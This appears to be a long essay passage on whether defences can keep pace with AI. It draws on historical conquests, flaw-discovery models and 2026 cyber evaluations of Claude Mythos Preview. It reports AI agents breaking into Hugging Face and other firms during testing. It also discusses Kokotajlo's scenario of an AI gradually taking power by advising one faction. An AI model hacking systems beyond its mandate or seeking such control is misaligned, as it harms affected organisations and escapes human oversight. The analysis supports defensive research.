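Kokotajlo's essay adds a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He did this without help from disease or civil war, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer large regions quickly, even if neither advantage is large. He thinks an AI might do the same by advising one group of people against another and gradually becoming the real ruler.

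He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have taken over Mexico. He suggests they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and historians would dispute much of this account. Matthew Restall argues that local people were central on both sides. Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarises his view that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall also calls Cortés "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities", according to The New York Review of Books, which makes exceptional cunning a weaker explanation for the conquest. In the University of Kansas's *'Conquest of Mexico' chronicles complex history of Spanish contact with New World*, the historian John Schwaller objects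 even to the phrase "Conquest of Mexico".

The choice of cases is also a problem. The conquistadors had some spectacular failures, although Kokotajlo writes that they did not have many for each success. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Portuguese made no comparable conquests in China or Japan. Anyone estimating how often small forces succeed has to count these cases too.

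The objections weaken the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire, but the precedent is still not reassuring. Tlaxcala had good reasons to join Cortés, and its people kept some privileges afterwards, but Spain ended up ruling both Tlaxcala and the Mexica. A newcomer with few resources can use those of its allies, who may each have sensible reasons of their own to help. Kokotajlo later read more of the history and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

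### Epidemics among people with no prior exposure

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés landed. It killed Cuitláhuac, the new Mexica ruler, within months of his taking power. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, but most adult Spaniards were immune because they had survived the disease as children. Kokotajlo thinks smallpox contributed fairly little to the fall of Tenochtitlan, since a huge army still had to fight its way in. This view may understate the effect of losing a ruler and many experienced soldiers just before a siege.

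Over the following century, the population of the Americas collapsed. In the most cited recent estimate, Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) combined regional studies and found that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and about 90% fewer in 1600. The starting number is very uncertain, and older estimates range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. If 6 million people remained in 1600, the loss would be 25% from a starting population of 8 million and 94% from 100 million. Most researchers now consider the lowest estimates much too low.

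The usual explanation is that smallpox, measles and influenza struck people who had no immunity. People can acquire immunity by surviving a disease such as smallpox, or inherit resistance, which takes generations to spread. When nobody has acquired immunity, adults and children fall ill together, and few people are left to fetch water, nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Many patients then die who would have survived with simple care.

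Two measles epidemics suggest that the death toll depends on much more than whether people have had the disease before. In 1846 measles returned to the Faroe Islands, in the North Atlantic, after 65 years. About 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders caught it, but fewer than 200 died. In Fiji, which had never had measles, an epidemic in 1875 killed perhaps a quarter of the population. Hardly anyone in either place had immunity from an earlier infection. The Faroese may have inherited some resistance from ancestors who had lived with the disease, but they also had better nursing and a steadier food supply, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each cause mattered.

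In *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), the historian David Jones argues that lack of immunity explains much less of the death toll in the Americas than people assume, and that poverty, hunger and displacement made the epidemics far deadlier. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, makes a similar case for North America but gives more weight to war and slavery.

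Their best evidence is from Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Columbus founded the first lasting Spanish colony. By 1514, a Spanish count had found only about 26,000 native Taíno. Estimates of their population in 1492 run from about 60,000 to 8 million, so even the lowest implies that it had fallen by more than half before smallpox arrived at the end of 1518. Other diseases may have come earlier, but the historian Andrés Reséndez mainly blames forced labour in the gold mines, along with hunger and violence.

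The two explanations are compatible, because hardship both makes an epidemic deadlier and prevents recovery afterwards. A population that loses 30% of its people and then grows by 1% a year returns to its old size in about 36 years. If forced labour and hunger instead make it shrink by 1% a year, it will halve in about 70 years, even without another epidemic. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, but no foreign power was seizing survivors' land or forcing them into mines, and Europe's population eventually recovered.

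Lack of immunity was therefore a real weakness, but it is a poor explanation for the whole collapse. A forecaster who attributed all the deaths to germs would overestimate what a new disease could do to an otherwise intact society, and underestimate what a milder one could do during a war or famine.

### Defenders who copied the weapon

Like the Incas, the Mapuche of southern Chile faced Spanish invaders, but they stayed independent for more than three centuries. The Spaniards began founding towns in Mapuche territory in 1550. In 1553 a Mapuche army killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Its leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's captive and looked after his horses, so he knew how Spanish cavalry fought and how quickly the horses tired.

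The Mapuche captured and bred horses, and were fighting on horseback by the end of the century. In 1598 they killed another governor, and by 1604 the Spaniards had lost all their towns south of the Biobío River. A treaty in 1641 recognised the river as the frontier. Adopting the horse did not protect the Mapuche permanently against newer capabilities, and Chile conquered them in the 1880s with railways, telegraphs and modern rifles.

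In New Zealand the new capability was the musket, and both attackers and defenders were Māori. In 1821 Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi, returned from England with several hundred muskets and led devastating raids on tribes that had few or none. The other tribes hurried to buy guns from European traders, mostly in exchange for flax. By the mid-1830s most had them, and large raids had become much riskier. By then, perhaps 20,000 people had died out of a population of around 100,000. Many of the quarrels predated the muskets, and newly introduced potatoes let war parties travel further, so muskets weren't the only cause.

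The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had no such chance. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with muskets. The roughly 1,700 Moriori had long banned killing in war, and they decided to obey that law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Only 101 remained by 1862, though many people today have Moriori ancestors. These deaths would not show up on Tabarrok's graph.

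### Who recovered and who did not

| Defenders | Time to respond | Access to the new capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | 28 months | A few captured weapons | State destroyed |
| Incas | 1 year before losing the capital | Some captured horses and weapons, mostly too late | State destroyed by 1572 |
| Mapuche | About 50 years | Horses they could breed | Independent until the 1880s |
| Māori tribes without muskets | 10 to 15 years | Muskets they could buy | New balance after heavy losses |
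| Moriori | A few weeks | None | Nearly exterminated |

The clearest difference between these cases is how much time the defenders had to adapt. All of them except the Moriori changed how they fought in response to the attacker, but the Mexica and the Incas lost their capitals before they could adapt enough. The source of the capability also mattered. Defenders could breed a herd from a few captured horses, but they couldn't use captured guns without powder. The Māori tribes depended on traders who were willing to sell to everyone.

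The Mapuche also had more time because they were harder to defeat all at once. They lived in many independent groups, with no emperor to capture and no capital to besiege. The Incas had a strong central government, which had helped them build a large empire but also allowed Pizarro to control much of it by holding the emperor prisoner. Forests and rivers gave the Mapuche refuges as well. The Incas had a refuge in the mountains, but it sheltered only a small part of the population, and the Spaniards eventually went in to destroy it.

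Initial naivety seems less important, because the Mexica understood the threat quickly and still lost. Naivety mattered most when one mistake was decisive, as when Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro with mostly unarmed attendants.

The attackers' dependence on their victims gave the victims little protection. Spanish settlers on Hispaniola lived off Taíno labour, so they had an interest in keeping the Taíno alive. But as the Taíno died, the settlers kept the mines and plantations running with captives from other islands and enslaved people from Africa. By about 1520 slave raids had nearly emptied the Bahamas. The snakes on Guam similarly survived by eating lizards after most of the birds had gone.

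## Weighing the arguments that defences will keep pace with AI

Most of the Māori tribes without muskets survived because they could buy the new weapon before the raids destroyed them. There are several arguments that society will cope with AI in a similar way: defenders will buy protection, use the same tools as the attackers, or get those tools first. Each argument applies to some attacks much better than others, mainly because attacks differ in how fast they do damage and who has to pay for the defence.

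### Buying protection that costs less than the loss

The substitution argument holds that defenders will buy protection when it costs less than the losses it prevents. If a new kind of fraud would cost a bank $50 million a year and a defence costs $5 million, the bank will buy the defence and lose $5 million instead of $50 million. A forecaster who projects the attackers' progress but holds the defence constant is therefore estimating an upper limit on losses. People who predicted that oil shortages would end industrial society made this mistake, because they left out the new wells and substitutes that high prices would make profitable.

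The history of attacks on US presidents fits the argument fairly well. Between 1865 and 1901, assassins killed three presidents with handguns at close range. Accurate long-range rifles later became cheap and common, yet assassins have killed only one president since. But that death also shows that defenders tend to buy protection only after an attack succeeds. John F. Kennedy was riding in an open car when a rifleman shot him in 1963, and the government rebuilt the car with armour and a fixed roof only afterwards. A country can replace its president, but a defender that needs a disaster to prompt it may not survive that disaster.

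The argument also holds only if defenders have enough time to adapt. If a protection takes three years to install and attackers ruin 20% of the unprotected firms each year, about half the firms are left when it is ready. At 80% a year, fewer than 1% are left. Both sides can adjust to a slow change, but a fast one can end in domination or extinction. Something similar happens when training a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI programs in which one makes fakes and the other is trained to spot them. If the detector gets too far ahead, the faker gets too little information about which changes would help, and it stops improving.

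For defences to keep pace, whoever buys the protection must also bear the loss from an attack. Suppose a cyberattack would cost a water company $1 million and its town $20 million. A $2 million defence that prevented it would be worth buying for the two together, but not for the company alone. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warns that the industries most exposed to sabotage, such as energy, water and healthcare, also have strong short-term reasons to stay connected to the internet. They put off investing in resilience because its value is almost impossible to measure until they need it.

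When protection is affordable, available in time and worth buying for those who have to pay, the argument is a good reason to expect that the balance won't break. We should still expect the balance to cost more to maintain, since the bank now pays an extra $5 million a year.

### More effort on both sides

AI could also make both sides more productive by the same amount. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that equal improvements often don't cancel out. Its models of two very different conflicts explain the result mentioned earlier, that growing investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later.

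One of the conflicts is a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each side can fit at most 10,000 soldiers at each place, and attackers lose two soldiers for each defender they overcome. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the attackers send all of theirs against 1,000 defenders, and 8,000 get through. With 30,000 on each side, the attackers can attack three places at full strength, and 12,000 get through. With 50,000, every place has 5,000 defenders, which is enough to stop a full-strength attack.

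The other conflict is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search finds one at random, possibly one that the same side has already found. If a side makes x searches per flaw, it finds a share of about 1 − exp(−x). The flaws that matter are those the attackers have found and the defenders have missed:

S = 100(1 − exp(−x)) exp(−x)

This gives about 9 flaws at x = 0.1, 25 at x = 0.69 and 5 at x = 3. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so more searching mostly gives attackers more to use. The number peaks when each side has found half of the flaws. Beyond that, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find.

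Doubling both sides' effort therefore helps attackers when effort is low and defenders when it is high. The attackers' total rises from 9 to 15 when x goes from 0.1 to 0.2, but falls from 17 to 5 when x goes from 1.5 to 3. Garfinkel and Dafoe's version has no repeated finds, but they report that diminishing returns like these don't change the basic pattern.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) is gloomier. He argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that AI-designed attacks will grow exponentially, so defenders will have to match that growth every year instead of improving once. In the model, however, defenders who stop at x = 3 have missed only 5 flaws, and attackers can't find more than those 5 however hard they search. Blank is right only if new flaws keep appearing, either because programmers write new code or because AI makes it possible to find new kinds of flaw. Both seem likely, but they can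 happen at very different speeds.

Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The formula treats a flaw as fixed once the defenders find it. If a user installs only 80% of the fixes, about 23 flaws still work against that user at x = 3, compared with 5 for someone who installs them all.
- It assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. In the extreme case, equal effort leaves the attackers with nothing.
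- It counts flaws, but sometimes one is enough. At x = 3 there is still a 99% chance that the attackers hold at least one, and the chance doesn't fall below 10% until x is almost 7. Where an attacker has to chain several flaws together, defenders are safe much sooner.

The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict either, because defenders benefit from more investment only if they can eventually cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each missile and stops 80% of them, 2 out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. It can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Adding more missiles and interceptors therefore keeps helping the attacker. Anyone who applies the pattern to another field has to show that defenders there can eventually cover every line of attack.

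### A new kind of flaw, or a head start

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between a technology that adds effort to an existing conflict and one that changes how the conflict works or starts a new conflict. Their result is about added effort, so it's much less reassuring about a capability that defenders have never faced.

Suppose both sides have searched a program thoroughly, at x = 3, and the attackers hold 5 flaws. A new AI model then lets both sides find another 100 flaws, of a kind that neither could detect before. For these flaws, both sides start again near x = 0.1, and the attackers' total rises to about 13. The total reaches 30 as the search continues, and falls to 9 only once both sides have searched for the new kind as thoroughly as the old. Each new kind of flaw repeats this cycle, so defenders who face a new one every year may never reach the safe part of the curve.

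A live example may have emerged in December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The statements followed recent advances in cryptography, though Mowshowitz thought the situation was still unclear. A general method for breaking a common type of encryption would at once expose every system that relied on it. But cryptographers had prepared replacements years earlier, and the US government had published its first standards for them in 2024, so the remaining task was to install them, which is slow work.

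A head start matters even more than a new kind of flaw. Suppose both sides are at x = 0.69 when a better tool arrives that raises whoever has it to x = 3:

| Who has the tool | Attackers' x | Defenders' x | Flaws only the attackers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.69 | 0.69 | 25 |
| Attackers only | 3 | 0.69 | 48 |
| Defenders only | 0.69 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The long-run result is the same whoever gets the tool first. But if attackers get it first, they hold about 20 times as many flaws during the gap, and a short gap can be long enough to do permanent damage.

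### Using the time before a capability spreads

Companies can give defenders access to a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* builds a general strategy on this kind of head start. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast. If that cost fell tenfold each year, an ability that cost $100 million to create would cost $100,000 three years later. A government that tried to keep the ability away from criminals forever would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this with a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

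She suggests treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Defenders can lengthen it by forecasting better or by delaying the release of models that anyone can download.

The time between foreseeing an ability and criminals getting it has to be longer than the preparation takes. Suppose experts foresee an ability 6 months before it appears, and criminals get it 6 months after. If hospitals need 36 months to replace their old systems, they'll be exposed for 24. Foreseeing the ability 6 months earlier and delaying its spread by 3 would cut this to 15. Replacing the systems in 20 months instead of 36 would also help, and defenders have more control over their own plans than over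 somebody else's release date.

Estimates of the buffer vary. Toner writes that an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The shorter estimate is safer for planning because a criminal can rent a large computer instead of waiting for the laptop version.

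Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. She restricts her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since nobody has experience of facing something more capable than people.

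*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presented a similar idea earlier. It argued that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, so society should also reduce the harm those systems do once they spread. This is persuasive, but a technology doesn't become easier to adapt to because it is hard to restrict.

### Speeding up defensive technology

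Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to choose which technologies arrive first. He argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit won't automatically choose them. He calls his approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralisation. In terms of the cost ratio, the aim is to lower the cost of defence before AI lowers the cost of attack. Cleaner indoor air is a good example, because it would reduce infections whatever germ came next and would help an attacker little.

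The emphasis on decentralisation comes from a worry that defenders could themselves break the balance. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues that people in an offence-favouring world constantly risk either a catastrophe or a ruler who takes permanent power by offering protection.

Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), applies this to the AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI well before anyone else and use the lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering race, because in both cases a group that considers itself good tries to get ahead of everyone else. He says he has only medium confidence in this argument. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he prefers wider defensive capacity,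 broader access to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and splitting up models' weights, presumably so that no single group controls them.

This conflicts with Toner's plan, because open release ends the buffer. In the model of software flaws, open release can help or hurt a weak defender. If a tool that everyone can use raises a small firm and its attackers from x = 0.1 to x = 0.69, the attackers' total rises from 9 to 25. If it raises both to x = 3, the total falls to 5. Access for everyone helps a weak defender only if the tool is good enough to find nearly all the flaws and the firm uses it. But Buterin's worry about permanent protectors doesn't depend on that calculation. Even if a closed lead improved security in the short run, people might be unable to take power back from whoever held that lead.

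It is also hard to know which technologies are defensive. Countryland's walls, in the imaginary quarrel described earlier, protected it from one neighbour but removed another neighbour's reason not to use biological weapons. Cleaner air seems to avoid this problem, but a tool that finds software flaws plainly doesn't. The case for defensive acceleration is strongest where a technology protects people without giving anyone a new way to attack, and many of the tools that AI makes cheaper don't meet that condition.

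### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan offer the broadest reason to expect adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI would change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also argued that the main approach to catastrophic risks should be resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

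Slow adoption of AI mainly protects jobs, because a company has to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before AI can replace its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip these steps. Slow adoption also makes the security problem worse, because hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt defences too.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for security on the history of software. When worms began spreading across the internet, people responded with better browsers, automatic testing and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers have better access to their own code than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while and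 that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

This is good evidence that a superhuman tool doesn't have to favour attackers. But website owners could restore their sites and learn from the attack, so the record is much weaker evidence about attacks that leave nobody able to learn. Those earlier tools also needed experts to turn a flaw into an attack, which AI agents can now often do by themselves.

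The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that relying on restrictions is brittle, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them. This is a strong argument against using restrictions as the only defence, but a weaker one against using them to buy time, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept might help in the short run. General measures such as backups and emergency plans help against surprises, but nobody can build a specific defence against an ability nobody has foreseen.

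In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance in cybersecurity. They still see the incidents as evidence that warning signs come early, because the agents attracted wide attention while they were far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding their tracks. That is encouraging, but the first skilful system may not give any warning.

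In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected part of defence and said it "must become central". The three authors expect society to change gradually, even if AI keeps improving fast, because people and organisations change slowly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with an easily checked result and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Breaking into a computer has an easily checked result, but persuading a thousand hospitals to replace old equipment is very open-ended. If the paper is right about this gap, AI could help attackers before it helps most defenders.

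In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) expects the framework to hold unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that improves later ones.

### Laws, many fronts and unused tools

Defenders have to obey laws that attackers ignore. A security company that knows how to fix a flaw usually can't repair a stranger's computer without permission, while a criminal can break in at once. In 2021 the FBI needed court approval to delete the back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of US email servers, and the operation didn't fix the underlying flaws. Laws on privacy, medical safety and public spending also slow defenders.

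The law restricts defenders, but it also helps them. Software makers can hire openly, share warnings and call the police, while criminals have to hide and can't easily trust one another. Parliaments can also change rules that get in the way. The legal disadvantage is therefore mostly a delay, which matters little against a slow threat but a great deal against one that does its damage in days.

Society also has to defend itself in many areas at once. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything, and that the same AI system may favour defence in one area and attack in another. If society has an independent 95% chance of holding out in each of ten areas, its chance of holding out in all ten is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

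That calculation can mislead, because a country can recover from most defeats. One that loses badly to online fraud, for example, still has its farms, courts and hospitals. The calculation should include only the areas where a single defeat could be irreversible. With two such areas instead of ten, the chance of holding out is 90%. But good prospects in software do not offset bad ones in biology, so it would be a mistake to average them and conclude that the balance is about even.

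Defences that exist may also go unused. Blank expects the best-protected companies to harden their systems while thousands of smaller organisations leave theirs unpatched for years. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments are slow to help because resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies and local bodies, whereas a single order from the executive can restrict an AI company. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) go further and argue that society can no longer absorb technological shocks consistently. Their examples, which include social media and junk food, show that institutions can respond slowly, but not that they have become slower. Gabe and Shimi also argue that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, but destructive uses don't always win, since modern encryption mostly helps defenders.

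### What would count against each argument

Each argument can fail in a way that people could notice before a disaster.

| Argument | What it depends on | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Affordable protection, bought in time by those who must pay | Exposed firms ignore cheap protection after clear warnings |
| More effort on both sides | A limited supply of flaws, and quick repairs | New kinds of flaw appear faster than defenders can deal with them |
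| Adaptation buffers | A warning period longer than the preparation takes | Criminals use an ability before most defences are ready |
| Defensive acceleration | Technologies that help defence far more than attack | Attackers benefit from supposedly defensive tools |
| Normal technology | No sudden leap in AI's abilities, and institutions that pay for resilience | AI takes over AI research, or resilience stays unfunded |

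Having five arguments is less reassuring than it seems, because very fast progress would undermine all of them at once. It would shorten the buffer, expose new flaws before anyone had fixed the old ones, and leave no time to buy or build protection. If each argument had a 30% chance of being wrong and the chances were independent, all five would fail only about 0.2% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance of such fast progress, the chance that all five fail together is at least 10%.

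## Applying the checks to software security

In 2026 a group of defenders got access before attackers to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was much better at finding software flaws than earlier tools. Mozilla used it to find flaws in Firefox, and researchers could measure how much such a head start helps. There was also less reassuring evidence that year, including a break-in by an AI agent and a serious weakness in the software behind most websites.

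### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came with better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work without help. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model can find a flaw and write a working attack, a task that used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test is closer to a real attack. The model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network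 in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better still. It finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

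The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but does not conclude that it could defeat a well-defended one.

Progress was also faster than the institute had expected. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, a rate that gives a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate.

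### What early access was worth

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Many had already been using it for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed in June. Chinese and Russian firms could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

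Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses this exclusion to estimate the effect of access. The study covers about 177,000 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Its main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. It compares growth in disclosures rather than totals. For example, if the Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling (3/1.5 = 2).

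| Glasswing firms | Before the launch | Change relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm each month | 29 | About 36 more |
| High-impact flaws disclosed per firm each month | 14 | About 23 more |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | 1.4% | Down 0.9 percentage points |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | 1.2% | Down 0.8 percentage points, or about 70% |

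Disclosures therefore more than doubled. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison made almost no difference, but those firms had only 10 flaws between them. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at the launch, and found an increase of only about 40%. That comparison has to stop in May because some of the 26 may have got access after that. The gain over Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the two results may not conflict.

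The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the flaws in the rise were new discoveries rather than old reports the firms had held back. The firms' own staff found about 4 flaws per firm each month before they had access and 32 afterwards. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file.

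So many discoveries might have overwhelmed the people who write the fixes. Mosk tested this with flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that records when each report reaches the software maker. The Glasswing firms did not become slower to fix these flaws relative to other firms, and the data rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13%.

That result covers only flaws that the firms have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms are disclosing about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take nearly two years, so fixing flaws may already be the slowest step.

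### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit does not. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.7%) within three months. After the launch, the number exploited was still about 6.5 a month. If the firms now disclose 760 flaws a month, the share drops to 0.9%.

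Mosk attributes the fall mainly to this dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established". The evidence is also uneven, because the fall relative to the Chinese firms is statistically significant over one month but not three, while the fall relative to the 26 large firms is significant over three months but not one.

Dilution affects the zero-day share even more directly, because defenders learn about many zero-days from attacks already under way, whereas scanning code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. More scanning therefore lowers the share almost automatically. If Glasswing were also taking flaws away from attackers, the number of zero-days should fall too, but so far it hasn't. An effect might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

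More disclosure at least did not bring a large increase in attacks. It could have, because attackers can also learn from published flaws, and the number of the firms' flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds. But because so few flaws are exploited, the study can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise.

Other limits make it risky to apply the results to ordinary organisations. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and they are among the world's largest software makers. The Chinese firms are smaller, follow different disclosure rules and had only eight flaws that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes. The attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so the study measures the effect of a head start for defenders rather than what happens when both sides have the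 same tool.

### Why attackers may still gain first

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the time it takes to find a flaw, write an attack and deceive people. Defenders also have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that people are using, and these tasks are harder to speed up.

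An invented example shows how the same tool can help both sides and still leave defenders worse off:

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | 30 | 3 |
| Defenders write and test a fix | 10 | 5 |
| Users install the fix | 60 | 55 |
| **Defence in total** | **100** | **63** |
| Attackers find the flaw | 30 | 3 |
| Attackers build and launch an attack | 20 | 2 |
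| **Attack in total** | **50** | **5** |

Defenders are much faster than before, but they now need a head start of 58 days instead of 50, because they spend most of their time on installation.

Mosk's results are compatible with this, because he measured only the first two steps of defence, at firms that had the tool when attackers did not. The National Academies considered the whole process, with both attackers and defenders using AI. Software makers can therefore find and fix flaws faster than before while their customers become less safe.

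The report's long-run outlook is more hopeful. Defenders can see the inside of their own systems, and AI could check those systems continuously instead of once a year. An attacker can't easily copy that advantage. The report also predicts that restrictions on the best models will give defenders some time but won't last, which is a premise of the argument for adaptation buffers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

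In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI carried out from start to finish, with many thousands of actions over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or the software it distributes.

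Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. An AI system that sorts security alerts noticed the intrusion. AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, taking hours instead of the usual days. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

The defenders first sent the records to leading commercial models, but safety filters meant to stop attackers blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The defenders had to run GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on their own computers instead. In tests that Mosk cites, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview at writing attacks, but it was good enough for this job. That made it more useful to the company than stronger models whose filters blocked its requests.

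Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said one of its models had caused the breach during testing. The breach was therefore not a criminal's attempt to do as much damage as possible, and OpenAI helped with the investigation. A hostile attacker with the same ability might have done much more harm.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the EU was still studying the two companies' answers about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

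### A worm that adapts

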